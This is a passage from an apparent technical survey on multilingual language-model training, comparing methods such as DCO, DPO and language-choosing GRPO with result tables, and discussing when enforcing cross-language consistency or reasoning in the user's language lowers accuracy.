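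This improves accuracy if the model tends to be more certain when it is right. Liu and colleagues checked whether that holds for Qwen2.5-14B using entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Entropy averaged 0.41 on questions the model got right and 0.98 on those it got wrong.

They trained five models on exam questions in 12 languages and compared DCO with DPO and with majority voting. In majority voting, the model answers a question in every language, and the most common answer becomes the preferred one. DPO used the correct answers, which DCO and majority voting don't need. The table gives the original accuracy in English and the average accuracy in the other languages, then the change in points.

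| Method | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen3-14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original accuracy | 72.5 / 58.1 | 76.6 / 67.3 | 57.3 / 45.8 |
| Majority voting | 0.0 / +4.1 | −2.1 / −1.1 | −2.2 / −5.0 |
| DCO | +4.0 / +9.6 | +0.4 / +1.3 | +7.5 / +7.6 |
| DPO | +7.8 / +13.9 | +2.7 / +4.2 | +8.0 / +8.8 |
| DPO, then DCO | +7.6 / +13.5 | +2.8 / +4.3 | +7.3 / +8.9 |

Liu and colleagues attribute the poor results of majority voting to languages in which models guess, such as Swahili and Yoruba, but they left both languages out of this experiment. Another possible reason is that majority voting gives every language equal weight, however uncertain the model is in it.

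When correct answers are available, DPO gives higher accuracy than DCO. Adding DCO afterwards hardly changes accuracy, but it makes the model rank the possible answers more similarly across languages. The combination gave the highest consistency for four of the five models.

Training with DCO on one subject also improved results in another. After training on 390 economics questions, Qwen2.5-14B gained 12.4 points in college mathematics in languages other than English and lost 0.4 points in English.

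### When agreement makes the model worse

The results change when the model is very weak in one of the languages. Liu and colleagues paired English with Swahili and with Yoruba, and varied β to control which language changed more. The table lists the change in English accuracy, the change in the other language's accuracy, and the consistency score. Before training, consistency was 49.4 for the Swahili pair and 45.7 for the Yoruba pair.

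| Setting | English / Swahili | Consistency | English / Yoruba | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal influence | −4.8 / +2.3 | 59.2 | −15.9 / −1.2 | 57.2 |
| English moves more | −11.7 / +0.2 | 59.5 | −20.0 / −1.2 | 55.4 |
| The other language moves more | slight gain / +4.2 | 56.6 | +3.0 / +1.4 | 51.7 |

Consistency rose in every setting, but least in the only one that improved accuracy in both languages. A model can become more consistent by getting worse in English, so a developer who tracked only consistency would choose the wrong setting.

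Protecting English works when the English answer is right. If B had been the correct answer in the earlier example, the same calculation would have replaced a correct Swahili answer with the wrong English one. Average accuracy can rise even if this happens on some questions.

When Guo and colleagues asked their model in Japanese which city has the fashion house Ferragamo's main store, it answered Rome in Japanese and English but correctly answered Florence in French. Training the Japanese answer to agree with the English one would have strengthened the error.

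Answers should sometimes differ between languages. Someone who asks in Japanese which number to call for an ambulance probably needs 119, while an American who asks in English needs 911. Liu and colleagues warn that enforcing consistency too strictly could erase legitimate differences between languages and cultures. It could also erase the differences in tone that Anthropic measured between languages, whether or not users want them.

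Guo and colleagues tested knowledge of this kind by writing questions about local facts and customs. They tried three methods that treat English as the standard, including the one by She and colleagues. All three lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's score in Chinese and Spanish, from 8.6 percent to between 6.2 and 6.6. But none lowered Llama 3.2 1B's score, and only two lowered Gemma 3 4B's. The test had only 288 questions in the two languages, so this is weak evidence that the methods do harm.

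Developers have several safeguards:

- Let the stronger language, which need not be English, change least. Liu and colleagues recommend choosing β on a small validation set and watching how many answers change in the language that should stay stable.
- Train on correct answers where they exist, so that English mistakes are less likely to spread.
- Name the country in questions about law, customs or public services, or leave such questions out of consistency training.
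- Test on questions that local speakers wrote, and count the answers that were right before training and wrong afterwards.

### Learning which language to answer in

Guo and colleagues propose an alternative to a fixed standard. Their method builds on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to each training question and training makes the above-average ones more likely. The answers are normally all in the question's language, but here a small program chooses other languages for some of them. It records which languages produce high-scoring answers for each topic and country and picks those more often, while still trying the rest. In the Qwen run, it came to favour Chinese for questions about China and Spanish for questions about France.

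The table gives the average score across five multilingual tests.

| Model | Original | GRPO | Learned choice of language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 21.4 | 22.2 | 22.3 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.6 | 30.4 | 32.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 45.8 | 46.7 | 46.9 |

The advantage over GRPO was clear only for Qwen, and most of it came from school mathematics. Qwen's score on local questions in Chinese and Spanish rose from 8.6 to 12.4 percent, but its score on a short version of Global-MMLU fell from 49.1 to 47.7. None of the training questions were in English, and the paper gives no separate results for English.

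Learning which language to answer in added little over mixing languages. Qwen averaged 31.9 when it wrote a quarter of its answers in the question's language and the rest in English. The advantage over GRPO also depended on a short round of fine-tuning beforehand, which taught the model to answer in whichever language the program requested. Without it, the average was 30.44, compared with 30.42 for GRPO. Each training step took about 60 percent longer than with GRPO.

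### Reinforcement learning with checkable answers

If a program can check whether an answer is correct, as in arithmetic or logic, training needs no judge. In *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) trained nine models of up to 8 billion parameters this way. A program generated puzzles in 11 languages and made them harder as the model improved. Each run had 500 steps, with 64 puzzles per step and eight attempts per puzzle.

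The table shows the average improvement in points on new puzzles of the kinds used in training.

| Language of the training puzzles | English | Spanish | Telugu | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 25.9 | 22.7 | 18.9 | 17.3 |
| Spanish | 24.0 | 27.5 | 20.4 | 18.6 |
| Swahili | 20.4 | 19.6 | 18.7 | 32.2 |
| All 11 languages | 23.8 | 24.2 | 22.6 | 20.7 |

Most of the improvement carried over between languages. Training in Swahili still gave by far the best result in Swahili, but its English score was 5.5 points lower than with English training. The 11-language run used the same total number of puzzles, so only about an eleventh of them were in each language. This probably explains why it gained so much less in Swahili than the Swahili-only run.

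These gains came with serious losses on other tasks. Qwen3 4B, which had already been trained to reason, improved by about a point on easy mathematics. On harder problems, its accuracy fell by an average of 15.7 points in the training language and 20.7 points in the others across the single-language runs. Training on English puzzles prevented most of this loss, while the 11-language mixture, which had a smaller share of English, was less reliable. Training Qwen3 models on Swahili or Telugu also caused severe losses on puzzles with a lot of English content.

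Dobler and colleagues ran each setting once and used no penalty for moving away from the original model. Such a penalty might reduce the losses, but it could also limit the gains. Until someone tries it, developers have good reason to keep English problems in the training mixture and to test the model on harder tasks than those used in training.

### The language in which a model reasons

*MET* (2026), a study of moral reasoning, requires models to reason in the user's language because someone who reads only Swahili can't check reasoning written in English. According to *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026), the developers of Magistral and MAI-Thinking-1 also used a reward in training to stop the models from mixing languages.

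Requiring a model to use the user's language without training it to do so lowers accuracy. In *MET*, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell by an average of 2.2 points. Dobler and colleagues cite earlier work by Qi and colleagues that found losses of 10 points or more.

Most of this loss in accuracy disappears with enough training. Lasbordes, Chatelain and Seddah (2026), in *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap*, translated about 500,000 English examples with full reasoning into five languages. For each language, they trained one copy of Qwen3-8B-Base to reason in that language and another to reason in English. The questions and answers for both copies were in the user's language. Each copy trained on 10 to 11 billion tokens. The table gives average accuracy on mathematics, science, general knowledge and programming.

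| Language | Reasons in the user's language | Same, with English middle layers | Reasons in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 72.4 | 74.7 | 75.0 |
| German | 72.6 | 75.2 | 75.7 |
| Spanish | 72.4 | 74.8 | 74.3 |
| Chinese | 70.8 | 71.6 | 73.9 |
| Swahili | 67.0 | 69.1 | 70.5 |

Reasoning in the user's language lowered scores by 1.9 to 3.5 points. The drop was much larger in competition mathematics, at 5 to 7 points in the high-resource languages and 12 in Swahili. In school mathematics, the Swahili model did better when it reasoned in Swahili (93.2 percent) than in English (89.7 percent). A translation program produced the reasoning examples, so better examples might reduce the loss further.

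The middle column shows the effect of combining two trained models. The researchers copied 8 or 10 of the middle layers from a model trained only on English examples into each of the other models. Like applying LoRA to selected layers, this method assumes that reasoning happens mainly in the middle layers. The combined models needed no further training and still reasoned in the user's language. For Chinese, copying 10 layers made about 60 percent of the reasoning switch to English, so the researchers copied only 8.

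Swahili scores depended far more on whether a model was trained on Swahili questions than on the language it reasoned in. The model trained only on English examples scored 38.0 percent in Swahili, while those trained on Swahili questions scored 67.0 or 70.5 percent. Training models to reason in other languages lowered their English scores to between 72.4 and 74.5 percent, compared with 77.0 percent for the model trained only on English.

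Dobler and colleagues found a similar drop in performance with reinforcement learning. They rewarded models for correct answers and gave an extra reward for reasoning either in English or in the language of the puzzle. Models scored higher when reasoning in English, by an average of 1.3 to 4.1 points depending on the model, and by more in Bengali, Telugu and Swahili. A reward can reinforce a language only if the model already uses it at least occasionally, so the researchers tested only languages that appeared in at least 2.5 percent of a model's reasoning at the start of training. The averages therefore leave out some of the hardest cases.

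Individual models can also do much worse than the average. Training Gemma 3 4B on Bengali puzzles with a reward for reasoning in Bengali lowered its score on easy mathematics well below the original model's. Training it on the same puzzles with a reward for reasoning in English raised the score substantially.
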